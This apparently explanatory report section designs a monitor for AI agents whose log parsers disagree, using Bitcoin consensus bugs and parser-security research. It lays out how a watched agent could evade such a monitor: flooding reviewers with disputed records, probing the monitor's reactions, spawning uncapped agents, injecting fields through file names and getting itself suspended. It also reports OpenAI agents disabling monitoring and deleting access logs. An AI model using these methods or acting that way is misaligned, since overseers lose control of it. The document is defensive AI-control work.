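On 9 October 2022, a user created an unusually large but valid transaction. Bitcoin Core accepted the block that contained it, but btcd and LND did not. Bitcoin Optech (2022), a technical newsletter, reports that both then failed to provide data from the most recent blocks. Transactions that the network had confirmed still appeared as unconfirmed in btcd. A developer quickly fixed the fault.

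On 1 November, the same user published another valid transaction that exceeded a different limit in btcd's code, and LND got stuck again. The first fix had removed one cause of disagreement, but the user found another within a month.

The stuck programs also seemed to work normally. After the October transaction, one operator reported on GitHub that his nodes had stopped at block 757921, although he could still send and receive payments. OSV's *CVE-2022-39389* (2022), an entry in a database of software flaws, likewise reports that LND could still make and forward payments but couldn't detect new events on the ledger. LND's users rely on those events to notice when a payment partner tries to cheat them, so they could have lost money.

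An AI monitor could fail in the same way. If it renews the agents' permissions as long as its software is running, it may keep renewing them while its parsers are stuck on one record. The monitor should therefore renew permissions only if it has recently read or quarantined the latest records.

The two transactions had much the same effect, but Marty (2022), a Bitcoin commentator, thought the first looked like an honest mistake and called the second an overt exploit. The evidence for intent in the second case came from outside the disagreement. In a discussion recorded by Bitcoin Optech (2022), participants noted that the sender had paid a fee of around $700, had apparently needed a miner's cooperation, and had included a message taunting LND's users. The sender also posted about it publicly. An agent that causes a disagreement on purpose is unlikely to leave such clear signs.

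### Hiding one record among thousands

Suppose that reviewers can check 100 disputed records a day and pick them at random from the n that arrive. If n is at least 100, the probability that they see a given record is:

`100 / n`

| Disputed records that day | Chance that reviewers see a given one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 200 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 1% |

An agent that wants to hide one record can therefore cut its chance of discovery from 100% to 1% by causing about 9,900 more disagreements. If sending disputed records has no downside for the agent, it has no reason to stop there, since 100,000 of them would cut the chance to 0.1%.

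If the monitor ranks records by their most harmful reading, the watched AI can fill the top of the list with alarming but harmless ones, because it chooses what the records contain. Random selection is harder to manipulate if the monitor draws the sample after the records arrive and the watched AI can't predict the draw. But every record that reviewers check from the top of the list leaves one fewer check for the sample. If they split their time equally between the two, the chance of seeing a given record outside the top of the list falls to about 0.5%.

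A flood of disagreements hides the record the agent wants to conceal, but the flood is easy to notice. If an agent normally causes one disagreement every nine days and has caused 9,900 today, the count shows that something is wrong before anyone opens a record. The flood helps the agent only if the monitor doesn't react to the count.

### A cap on each source

The monitor can limit how many disagreements each agent may cause. Once an agent exceeds its limit, the monitor suspends the agent and keeps its disputed records for review. The logging software identifies the agent and the task in each record's header.

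The cap limits what an agent can gain by causing disagreements. Suppose the other agents cause 100 disagreements a day by accident and the cap is three. An agent can add only three disputed records without losing its ability to act, so reviewers who check 100 of the 103 have a 97% chance of seeing the one that matters, compared with 1% without the cap. The cap also slows an agent that is trying to learn about the monitor, because each attempt uses part of its allowance.

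A low cap will also suspend harmless agents. If 900 agents cause 100 accidental disagreements a day between them, the average is λ = 100/900, or about 0.11 per agent. If the disagreements are independent, the probability that an agent exceeds a cap of c in one day is:

`1 − Σⱼ₌₀ᶜ e^(−λ) λʲ / j!`

| Cap per agent per day | Agents suspended by accident | Disputed records if all 900 agents reach the cap | Chance that 100 checks include a given one |
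|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 5 a day | 900 | 11% |
| 2 | about one every 5 days | 1,800 | 5.6% |
| 3 | about one every 6 months | 2,700 | 3.7% |

An individual cap helps little if all the agents work together, as the last two columns show. The monitor therefore also needs a limit on total disagreements, such as 200 a day, above which operators investigate the whole group. With 100 accidental disagreements and a cap of three per agent, at least 34 agents would have to take part to exceed that limit.

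An agent could also evade the cap by starting other agents, each with a new allowance, so any agents it launches should share its allowance. This works only if the monitor covers them, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI found several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

With a cap of three, a harmless agent would exceed the cap on only about six days in a million if accidental disagreements were independent. When an agent does exceed it, the disagreements almost certainly have a common cause, but that cause could be a broken tool. For example, the backup tool that writes very long numbers would get its agent suspended after four records, and the company might lose a night's backups. The monitor can avoid this by counting disagreements with the same pattern as one, as long as every parser's reading of every record is harmless. An agent gains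 little from repeating such records, since none of the readings describes anything it would need to hide.

The cap also gives an agent an easy way to get itself suspended. It might do this to avoid a task, end a test or delay work that depends on it, and a suspension over disputed records would look more like a technical fault than a refusal. This usually adds little, because an agent can already stop working or do the task badly. It matters more if the suspension affects more than that agent. If the monitor suspends the whole system, one agent can stop the other 899. If operators hand the task to a backup with wider permissions or weaker monitoring, the agent can trigger that handover. A suspension should therefore stop only the source, and whatever replaces it should face the same checks.

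### Who caused the disagreement

The agent that sends a record may not have written the part that made the parsers disagree. A record of a web search may quote a page the agent found, and a record of a command may contain its output. Someone who controls a web page could therefore make an innocent agent exceed its cap.

Such an attack could affect many agents for a long time. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the planted text was in a file that describes a software project. Every agent that later worked on the project could read it, including other developers' agents. A monitor with a strict cap might suspend them all, one after another.

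Developers of payment software have faced a similar problem. A payment on the Lightning Network passes through several computers, and if it fails, one of them may garble the error message so that nobody can tell where the failure occurred. In the Bitcoin Optech discussion, the developer Joost Jager recalled how three programs handled this. LND penalized every computer on the route, including those that had done nothing wrong. Core Lightning penalized none, so the one that garbled the message could do it again. Eclair avoided the computers only for that one payment, which comes closest to suspending a task while someone investigates.

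Jager proposed that each computer add a code to the error message so that the sender could identify which computer had altered it. The drawback was that an error message would grow to about 12 kilobytes. A monitor's logging software can similarly mark which bytes came from the agent, a tool or a web page. It should store these marks in the record's header as a list of byte positions.

If the parsers' readings first differ inside the quoted web page, the page probably caused the disagreement. That doesn't clear the agent, which may have chosen the page for that reason, or even have written it. Investigators can test the possibilities separately:

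- They can have the logging software record the same page without the agent. If the parsers disagree again, the page alone is enough to cause the disagreement.
- They can look for other agents that read the page. If those agents' records are also in dispute, the first agent probably had no special role.
- They can check how the agent came to the page. An agent that followed the first search result is less suspicious than one that went straight to an obscure address unrelated to its task.

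These tests can show which text caused the disagreement, but often not why the agent sent it. The forensics firm Asymmetric Security had the same problem when it examined OpenAI agents that had collected data from 55 websites and then deleted access logs or made them inaccessible. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, the firm couldn't determine whether the agents were deliberately covering their tracks or working within the constraints of a test.

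The operators should therefore require less evidence for suspending an agent than for accusing it. They can reverse a suspension within the hour if a web page turns out to have caused the disagreement. Before withdrawing or retraining a model, they need evidence about the agent's own part in the disagreement. Retraining on a mistaken accusation could also do harm by teaching the agent to avoid certain pages or leave them out of its records.

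### What the monitor's reactions reveal

Even behind a one-way link, an agent can notice that the monitor has stopped it. If it sends an odd record and can keep working normally, it has some evidence that the parsers agreed or that the monitor ignored the difference.

When the monitor either reacts or doesn't, the agent learns at most one bit of information, so 20 such tests could in principle distinguish between about a million possibilities. Most would reveal much less in practice, because accidents and network faults also interrupt agents. An agent can combine results from different tasks only if it keeps notes between them or shares notes with other agents.

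The monitor can make each reaction less informative by delaying it. Suppose that an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, evenly spread, and that the monitor suspends agents only at the end of a fixed period:

| When the monitor reacts | Average delay | Actions the agent takes meanwhile | Records that could have caused the reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | none | none | 1 |
| At the end of each hour | 30 minutes | about 21 | about 42 |
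| At the end of each day | 12 hours | about 500 | about 1,000 |

With a longer batching period, the agent learns less from each suspension but can do more harm before it is suspended. Batching only slows the leak of information, because an agent can still narrow down the cause by repeating its attempts over many periods. With one reaction a day, it would need at least 20 days to collect 20 bits.

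Operators could also pause agents at random, so that a pause no longer proves that the monitor has noticed something. Suppose the monitor pauses one agent for 15 minutes after each of the 100 daily disagreements and adds 900 random pauses a day, about one per agent. The lost time rises from about 0.1% to 1.2% of all agent-hours. The random pauses achieve little if the monitor still reacts to disagreements at once. A random pause has only about a 1% chance of beginning in the 15 minutes after an odd record, so an agent paused then can be fairly sure that the record was the reason. If the monitor instead waits for a random time of up to a day, the agent learns much less from a pause, because it had a 63% chance of a random pause that day anyway.

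Delays of this length are acceptable only for actions that the operators can undo. For irreversible actions, the gate can hold every request for the same time, say 30 minutes, whether or not the parsers disagree about it. If reviewers find a disputed request harmless within that time, the gate releases it on schedule, and the agent sees no sign of the dispute. If they refuse it, the agent should get the same brief refusal as for any other forbidden action, so that it can't tell whether a parser disagreement or a rule led to the refusal. The drawback is a half-hour delay for every irreversible action, including the great majority on which the parsers agree.

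## Combining the responses into one policy

Discarding records, voting, stopping agents and calling reviewers each fail on some disputed records, and a monitored AI can exploit all four. One view is therefore that designers should remove most causes of disagreement before any record arrives, leaving the adjudicator little to do. This works well against accidental disagreements, but the monitor still needs a policy for the rest.

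### Preventing disagreements

Parsers disagree about the file-copy record with two statuses because JSON permits repeated names. If the monitor's format forbids them, every correct parser must reject the record, so the parsers agree. Forbidding trailing commas and field names that differ only in case prevents disagreement in the same way. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) advises designers to choose the most restrictive input definition that serves the program's purpose. For a log record, that could mean a fixed list of fields, a maximum length for each, no nesting, and account numbers stored as text so that no parser rounds them.

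Some formats are hard to check because one part's validity depends on another. If a message and an object inside it each state a length, the parser must confirm that the two lengths fit together. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL arose because the code skipped that check. XML documents can also make a parser fetch and insert other text before it has finished checking them. Bratus and colleagues counted 850 published vulnerabilities related to XML and 96 related to JSON, which has no such feature. The counts don't account for how widely or how long people have used each format, so they are only weak evidence that the simpler format is safer.

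Unknown fields are harder to handle. Suppose an updated tool adds the field "recursive" to its deletion records. One parser passes the field on, another drops it and a third rejects the record. Requiring all parsers to reject unknown fields ends the disagreement, but the monitor then can't read any of the tool's deletion records. *VUPER* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in 5G phone networks, where old equipment has to skip fields it doesn't recognize, because rejecting the messages would stop it from working with newer equipment. The problem is easier for a monitor's operators if they control both the parsers and the logging software, because they can update the parsers first.

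When all the parsers reject a record, the monitor has no reading of it. It should keep the bytes and assume the worst action that the agent's permissions allow, as it would if every parser had crashed. But a rejection suggests a fault or tampering, because working logging software never writes an invalid record. By the earlier calculation, the rarer benign disagreements are, the more likely each remaining disagreement is to be hostile.

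Strictness goes against the advice of the internet's early designers, who told programmers to be liberal in what they accept. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) notes that generations of programmers learned from software built on that advice. *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023) explains how tolerated faults become permanent. For example, some web servers broke off a connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty extension, and so many of these servers were in use that developers of client software had to avoid that ending.

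Thomson and Schinazi recommend treating unspecified input as a fatal error, so that someone notices the fault and fixes it. This works best when the receiver can send an error message back. A monitor on a one-way link can't, so its operators have to report the fault to the logging software's developers. The advice also assumes that people can update the software promptly.

### One permitted way to write each record

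Even a strict format may allow several ways of writing the same content. A canonical form allows only one. Let s be the program that writes content as bytes and p the parser that reads them. Zhou and colleagues describe two properties that a format with a canonical form should have:

- `p(s(a)) = a` for any content a. Writing the content and reading it back returns the same content, so two different contents never share the same bytes.
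- `s(p(b)) = b` for any bytes b that the parser accepts. Reading the bytes and writing the result reproduces them exactly, so the parser never accepts two encodings of the same content.

A monitor can test the second property on every record by writing each parser's reading back out as bytes and comparing the result with what arrived. With the two-status record, parser A keeps "started" and parser B keeps "finished". Each then writes out a record with a single status, which doesn't match the original, so both reject it even though neither checks for repeated names.

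The check misses errors that cancel out. If a programmer swaps the codes for "read" and "write" in a table that both the parser and the writing program use, the bytes will match even though the reading is wrong. Only a parser with a separately written table would reveal the mistake.

In *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic*, Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues (2025) gave the first proof that the deterministic version of CBOR, a binary format with a structure like JSON's, has a canonical form. They also proved that two standards built on CBOR are unambiguous, but only after adapting the standards' specifications.

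*CBCL* (2026) presents a language for messages between AI agents, which uses a canonical form when it signs them. The length of each string comes before its text, as in this record of a write:

`(6:action5:write6:folder6:public)`

The parser has the end position of "public" before it reads the word, so a bracket or quotation mark inside a folder's name can't end the name early.

Parsers can disagree even when a format has a canonical form. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) credits an earlier project with the first formal proof that DER, the encoding used for digital certificates, is canonical. Yet the six certificate libraries discussed earlier rejected very different shares of the same collection. Some of those differences concerned the certificates' contents rather than their encoding, but the libraries clearly didn't all enforce the same rules despite the standard.

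### Who writes the records

How much a strict format achieves depends on who controls the program that writes the records. If the operators' logging software builds each record from separate values, the agent can influence only the text inside the strings. But careless software may simply paste text together. Suppose that an agent writes to the payroll folder and names its file `a.txt", "folder": "public`. If the logging software puts that name between quotation marks without changing it, the record becomes:

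`{"action": "write", "folder": "payroll", "file": "a.txt", "folder": "public"}`

The agent has added a second folder, and any parser that keeps the last value returns "public". Bratus and colleagues recommend an "unparser", which is the only component allowed to write output and encodes special characters so they can't be mistaken for structure. It would put a backslash before each quotation mark in the file's name, which would keep the whole name in one field.

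An agent that can alter the logging software, or write to the link directly, can ignore these rules. The two OpenAI coding agents that weakened their own monitoring show that operators can't rule this out. The canonical form therefore constrains the sender only if the monitor checks each record on arrival. Even then, an agent that controls the writing program can send a canonical record of something that never happened.

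### One verified parser or several ordinary ones

If the format is strict enough, a designer may wonder why the monitor needs more than one parser. The best-known argument for simple formats comes from language-theoretic security, which treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue that nobody can secure a system in practice if its inputs are hard to parse, and that complex formats make it hard to tell whether two parsers are equivalent.

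A general procedure can decide whether two simple grammars describe the same set of inputs, but mathematicians have proved that no such procedure exists for more complex grammars. Designers who use a complex format therefore can't be sure that their parsers will always agree, however long they test them. If the format is simple, they can generate a parser directly from the grammar, and each additional parser mainly adds code that the agent can attack.

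Formal verification strengthens the case for a single parser. A computer-checked proof that a program meets its specification can exclude classes of error that testing might miss. Zhou and colleagues built a verified parser for UPER, a compact encoding used in phone networks, and compared 11 other parsers with it. They found 20 types of inconsistency and demonstrated four attacks on widely used 4G and 5G software. The verified parser was about four times slower than C libraries but four times faster than Python ones, so speed alone needn't rule out using one in a monitor.

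But these results also support redundancy, since the researchers found the errors by comparing parsers, which a monitor with only one parser couldn't do. A proof also covers only the properties someone wrote down. The UPER standard exists only as descriptive text, and if the researchers had misunderstood a sentence while formalizing it, they would have proved the wrong property.

Zhou and colleagues also chose not to require the parser to use its whole input, because leftover bits don't change the value it has decoded. But leftover bytes matter for a monitor because they could be a second record, like the deletion that followed a harmless read in the earlier example of a partial reading. Sassaman and colleagues acknowledge that even a provably correct parser doesn't make a system unexploitable.

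A good compromise is to run one verified parser alongside at least one other that different people wrote from the specification. CBCL's developers did something similar in testing when they checked a Rust parser against one they had verified with the proof system Lean. A monitor could make the same comparison on every record. When the two parsers disagree, the verified one is more likely to be right, but the difference may also reveal a gap in the specification. If the operators can't choose the format, or no verified parser exists for it, the best they can do is run several ordinary parsers.

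### When a review is worth its cost

Some disagreements will remain after prevention, and the adjudicator has to decide which of them to send to a person. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule, the system should decline when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from declining.

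For a monitor, declining means asking for a review. Let q now be the chance that the provisional reading is wrong in a way that matters, L the loss if it is, and c the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected loss is q × L. With one, the cost is c, if the reviewer is always right and answers in time. So a review is worthwhile when:

`q × L > c`

Suppose two parsers return "public" and one returns "payroll", and the monitor provisionally lets the agent continue. If q is 0.9% and an undetected write to the payroll folder would cost $20,000, the expected loss is $180. A five-minute review at $60 an hour costs $5, so the review is worthwhile. If the parsers disagree about a temporary file and an error would cost $100, the expected loss is 90 cents, and the monitor should not ask for a review.

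Reviewers make mistakes. If they recognize only a share r of the wrong readings, a review reduces the expected loss by r × q × L, and it is justified only when that reduction exceeds c. With r at 80%, reviewing the payroll record is worth $144 instead of $180.

### When reviewers run out of time

The right value for c, the cost of a review, is $5 only while reviewers have time to spare. Suppose that 500 disagreements arise in a day, 50 with an expected loss of $180 each, 150 with $20 each, and 300 with 90 cents each. At $5 a review, the 200 disagreements in the first two groups are worth reviewing, but a single reviewer can check only 96. The reviewer should check all 50 in the first group and 46 in the second. Checking any other disagreement would displace a review worth $20, so the effective value of c rises to $20.

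Franc and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. When a system can decline only a limited share of its inputs, the best rule is still a threshold on expected loss, and the limit sets the threshold. If several cases fall exactly at the threshold, the system chooses among them at random. In the example, the monitor would draw the 46 at random from the 150.

The limit on reviewers' workload has to apply to a realistic period. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that balancing people's workload over a month is not the same as balancing it daily. For example, a reviewer who can check 2,880 records in 30 days can't check 2,000 in one day.

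A backlog raises the price further if tasks stay suspended while they wait. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, studied a language model that can pass questions to human experts with limited time. In their model, passing on a question is worthwhile only if the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the congestion it adds. Suppose that b records are already waiting, that the reviewer finishes one every five minutes, and that each suspended task costs w per five minutes. If no more records arrive, the effective cost of one more review is:

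`c + w × (b + 1)`

With c at $5, w at 20 cents and 100 records waiting, that comes to $25.20. Records with an expected loss of $20 no longer qualify, although they would if the queue were empty.

All of this depends on a good estimate of q. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A monitor could likewise set separate thresholds for disputes about folders, numbers and dates.

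When a pattern of disagreement is new, the monitor has no history from which to estimate q. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in a system's training data. The second group includes inputs designed to mislead the system. The monitor should therefore send the first few examples of any new pattern to a reviewer, whatever the formula gives.

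### A graded policy in seven steps

Internet routing provides a precedent for matching the response to the error. Routers exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which originally required a router to reset the whole connection after one invalid update. According to Thomson and Schinazi, many developers never implemented this rule. In many networks, routers instead treated only the affected route as withdrawn, and a later standard specified the required action for each kind of error. Operators will probably also bypass a monitor whose rules are too severe, so a milder rule that they follow may protect them better.

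A graded policy for a monitor could have these steps:

1. Keep the raw bytes. The monitor stores each record before any parser reads it. Storage alone stops nothing, and an agent could try to fill it with enormous records. The logging software therefore needs a size limit, and it should report every record that exceeds the limit.

2. Classify the disagreement. The adjudicator notes which parsers differ, about which field and in what way. This relies on the same readings that are in dispute. If one parser has misjudged where a field ends, a dispute about the folder may look like one about the date. When the parsers also report different byte positions, the adjudicator should treat the disagreement as a new pattern.

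3. Act provisionally on the most alarming plausible reading. A reading is plausible if the parser finished and the agent's permissions would have allowed the action. The monitor suspends the task if that reading describes something harmful, and otherwise lets it continue. One faulty parser that returns "delete" for thousands of harmless records could then suspend thousands of tasks. Operators need a way to exclude such a parser from this step while still comparing its readings. Permission settings can also be wrong, so the monitor should log the implausible readings too.

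4. Group repeats. The monitor counts repeats of one pattern as one case, but only if every reading is harmless. This restriction makes the step much less useful when many harmless records have an alarming reading.

5. Escalate by consequence. Reviewers start with the records that have the highest expected loss. For a task that is already suspended, the likely error is a needless stop. If the alarming reading is wrong 99% of the time and a day's suspension costs $50, the expected loss is $49.50, so it is still worth paying $5 to release the task. The losses are guesses, so reviewers should still check a random sample as well.

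6. Suspend the source at its cap. This limits a flood, but an agent that knows the cap can stay below it and send one carefully chosen record.

7. Repair the parser or the specification. Engineers compare the disputed bytes with the specification and correct whichever parser is wrong. If the specification permits both readings, they change the specification first. It is tempting to save time by making the dissenting parser behave like the others, which lowers the benign rate just as well. But if the majority was wrong, this copies the error into the only parser that could have revealed it.

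### Exceptions that become blind spots

Operators will want to silence a known harmless difference while they wait for a repair. For example, one parser rounds the backup tool's long file sizes, which causes 5,000 disagreements in one night. If an engineer sets the adjudicator to ignore all small differences between long numbers, it will also ignore small differences in account numbers.

Even a narrower exception permits two readings of the same bytes, which the strict format was meant to prevent. It also hides the evidence that would show when the exception has become unsafe. Saketos and colleagues describe the same problem in their setting, where the system learns whether an answer was right only if it consults an expert. If early results make the system too confident about one kind of case, it stops consulting the expert and never finds its mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by using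 a pessimistic estimate of accuracy until enough expert reviews have come in.

That remedy assumes that each kind of case has a constant error rate, but an agent can easily break that assumption. It could send harmless records of one kind until the monitor's estimate became favorable, then send a hostile record of the same kind. It could also find the exceptions by trial and error, since odd records that match an exception never lead to a suspension.

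An exception should name one tool, one field and one pair of parsers. It should apply only if all the other fields match and every reading is harmless, and it should expire on a fixed date. Reviewers should keep checking a sample of the records it covers. Checking ten of the 5,000 each night takes 50 minutes and gives them a 0.2% chance of seeing any particular record, so the sample is mainly useful for showing that the tool's behavior has changed. It is safer to treat each exception as an unfinished repair and remove it once engineers have fixed the parser.

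### Two days compared

The responses are easiest to compare on the same records. The comparison uses the monitor from earlier examples on an ordinary day and on a day when one agent causes 10,000 disputes on purpose. All the figures are illustrative and rest on these assumptions:

- The monitor reads a log of 1,000,000 records a day from 900 agents, and it can suspend any agent's task.
- Its three parsers disagree on 100 harmless records a day by accident. In 40 of these, at least one reading is alarming.
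- One disputed record a day is hostile. Every dispute splits the parsers two to one. Two parsers read the hostile record correctly half the time, one does 40% of the time, and none does 10% of the time.
- A correct reading of the hostile record is always alarming, and an incorrect one never is.
- One desk, staffed around the clock, reviews a record every five minutes, or 288 a day. Reviewers recognize 80% of the hostile records they examine and never mistake a harmless record for a hostile one.
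- On the second day, one agent sends 10,000 harmless disputed records in a burst just after midnight, before any suspension can take effect. The day's hostile record is at a random place among them.
- Failing closed means suspending the task until someone has reviewed the record. Under this response and under escalation of everything, reviewers take records in order of arrival.
- Under the graded policy, the cap is three disputes a day for each agent. Reviewers check every dispute that has an alarming reading and a random 20 of the others. They spend two hours investigating an agent that exceeds its cap, which stays suspended for the rest of the day.
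- A hostile record counts as missed if its sender is still free to work at the end of the day.

Each cell gives the figure for the ordinary day, then the figure for the day of the burst. Fractional counts of hostile records are averages over many such days.

| Response | Records lost | Reviewer hours | Needless stoppages | Hostile records missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 101 / 10,101 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
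| Trust the majority | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| Escalate everything | 0 / 0 | 8.4 / 24 (842 needed) | 0 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.98 |
| Fail closed | 0 / 0 | 8.4 / 24 (842 needed) | 100 for about 8 minutes each / 100 for about 5 weeks each | 0.2 / 0 |
| Graded policy | 0 / 0 | 5.1 / 7 | 40 / 40 | 0.25 / 0 |

The majority vote misses half of the hostile records because of the assumption about how often two parsers are right. If an agent had found a record that fools two parsers, the vote would miss all of the hostile records. Escalating every disputed record works well on the ordinary day but fails on the day of the burst, when reviewers reach fewer than 3% of them.

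On the ordinary day, failing closed misses slightly fewer hostile records than the graded policy, because a person examines every dispute. Under the graded policy, reviewers skip most disputes that look harmless under every reading, including a few hostile records that no parser read correctly. Operators with reviewers to spare could reasonably choose to fail closed when accidental disagreements are this rare. Failing closed becomes impractical in the burst, because the flood occupies reviewers for 35 days while tasks suspended over other agents' accidental disputes wait behind it. The graded policy avoids this delay by counting disputes by source and investigating the flooding agent as one case.

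The two zeros in the last column make both policies look better than they are. The monitor catches the sender for flooding the reviewers, and may do so only after the hostile action is complete. An agent that knew about the cap would send only the hostile record, and its chance of being caught would be the same as on the ordinary day.

The graded policy would also do much worse if the 10,000 disputes came from all 900 agents, about 11 each, for instance because every agent had read the same planted document. The monitor would then suspend the entire system, unless every reading was harmless, which would let it count the repeats as one case.

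The results depend most on how often the parsers disagree on harmless records. If that rate were 1% instead of 0.01%, accidents alone would cause 10,000 disputes a day. If 40% of those disputes still had an alarming reading, the graded policy would need about 333 hours of review every day, or 14 desks staffed around the clock. At that rate, the operators would do better to tighten the format and repair the parsers than to adjust the policy.
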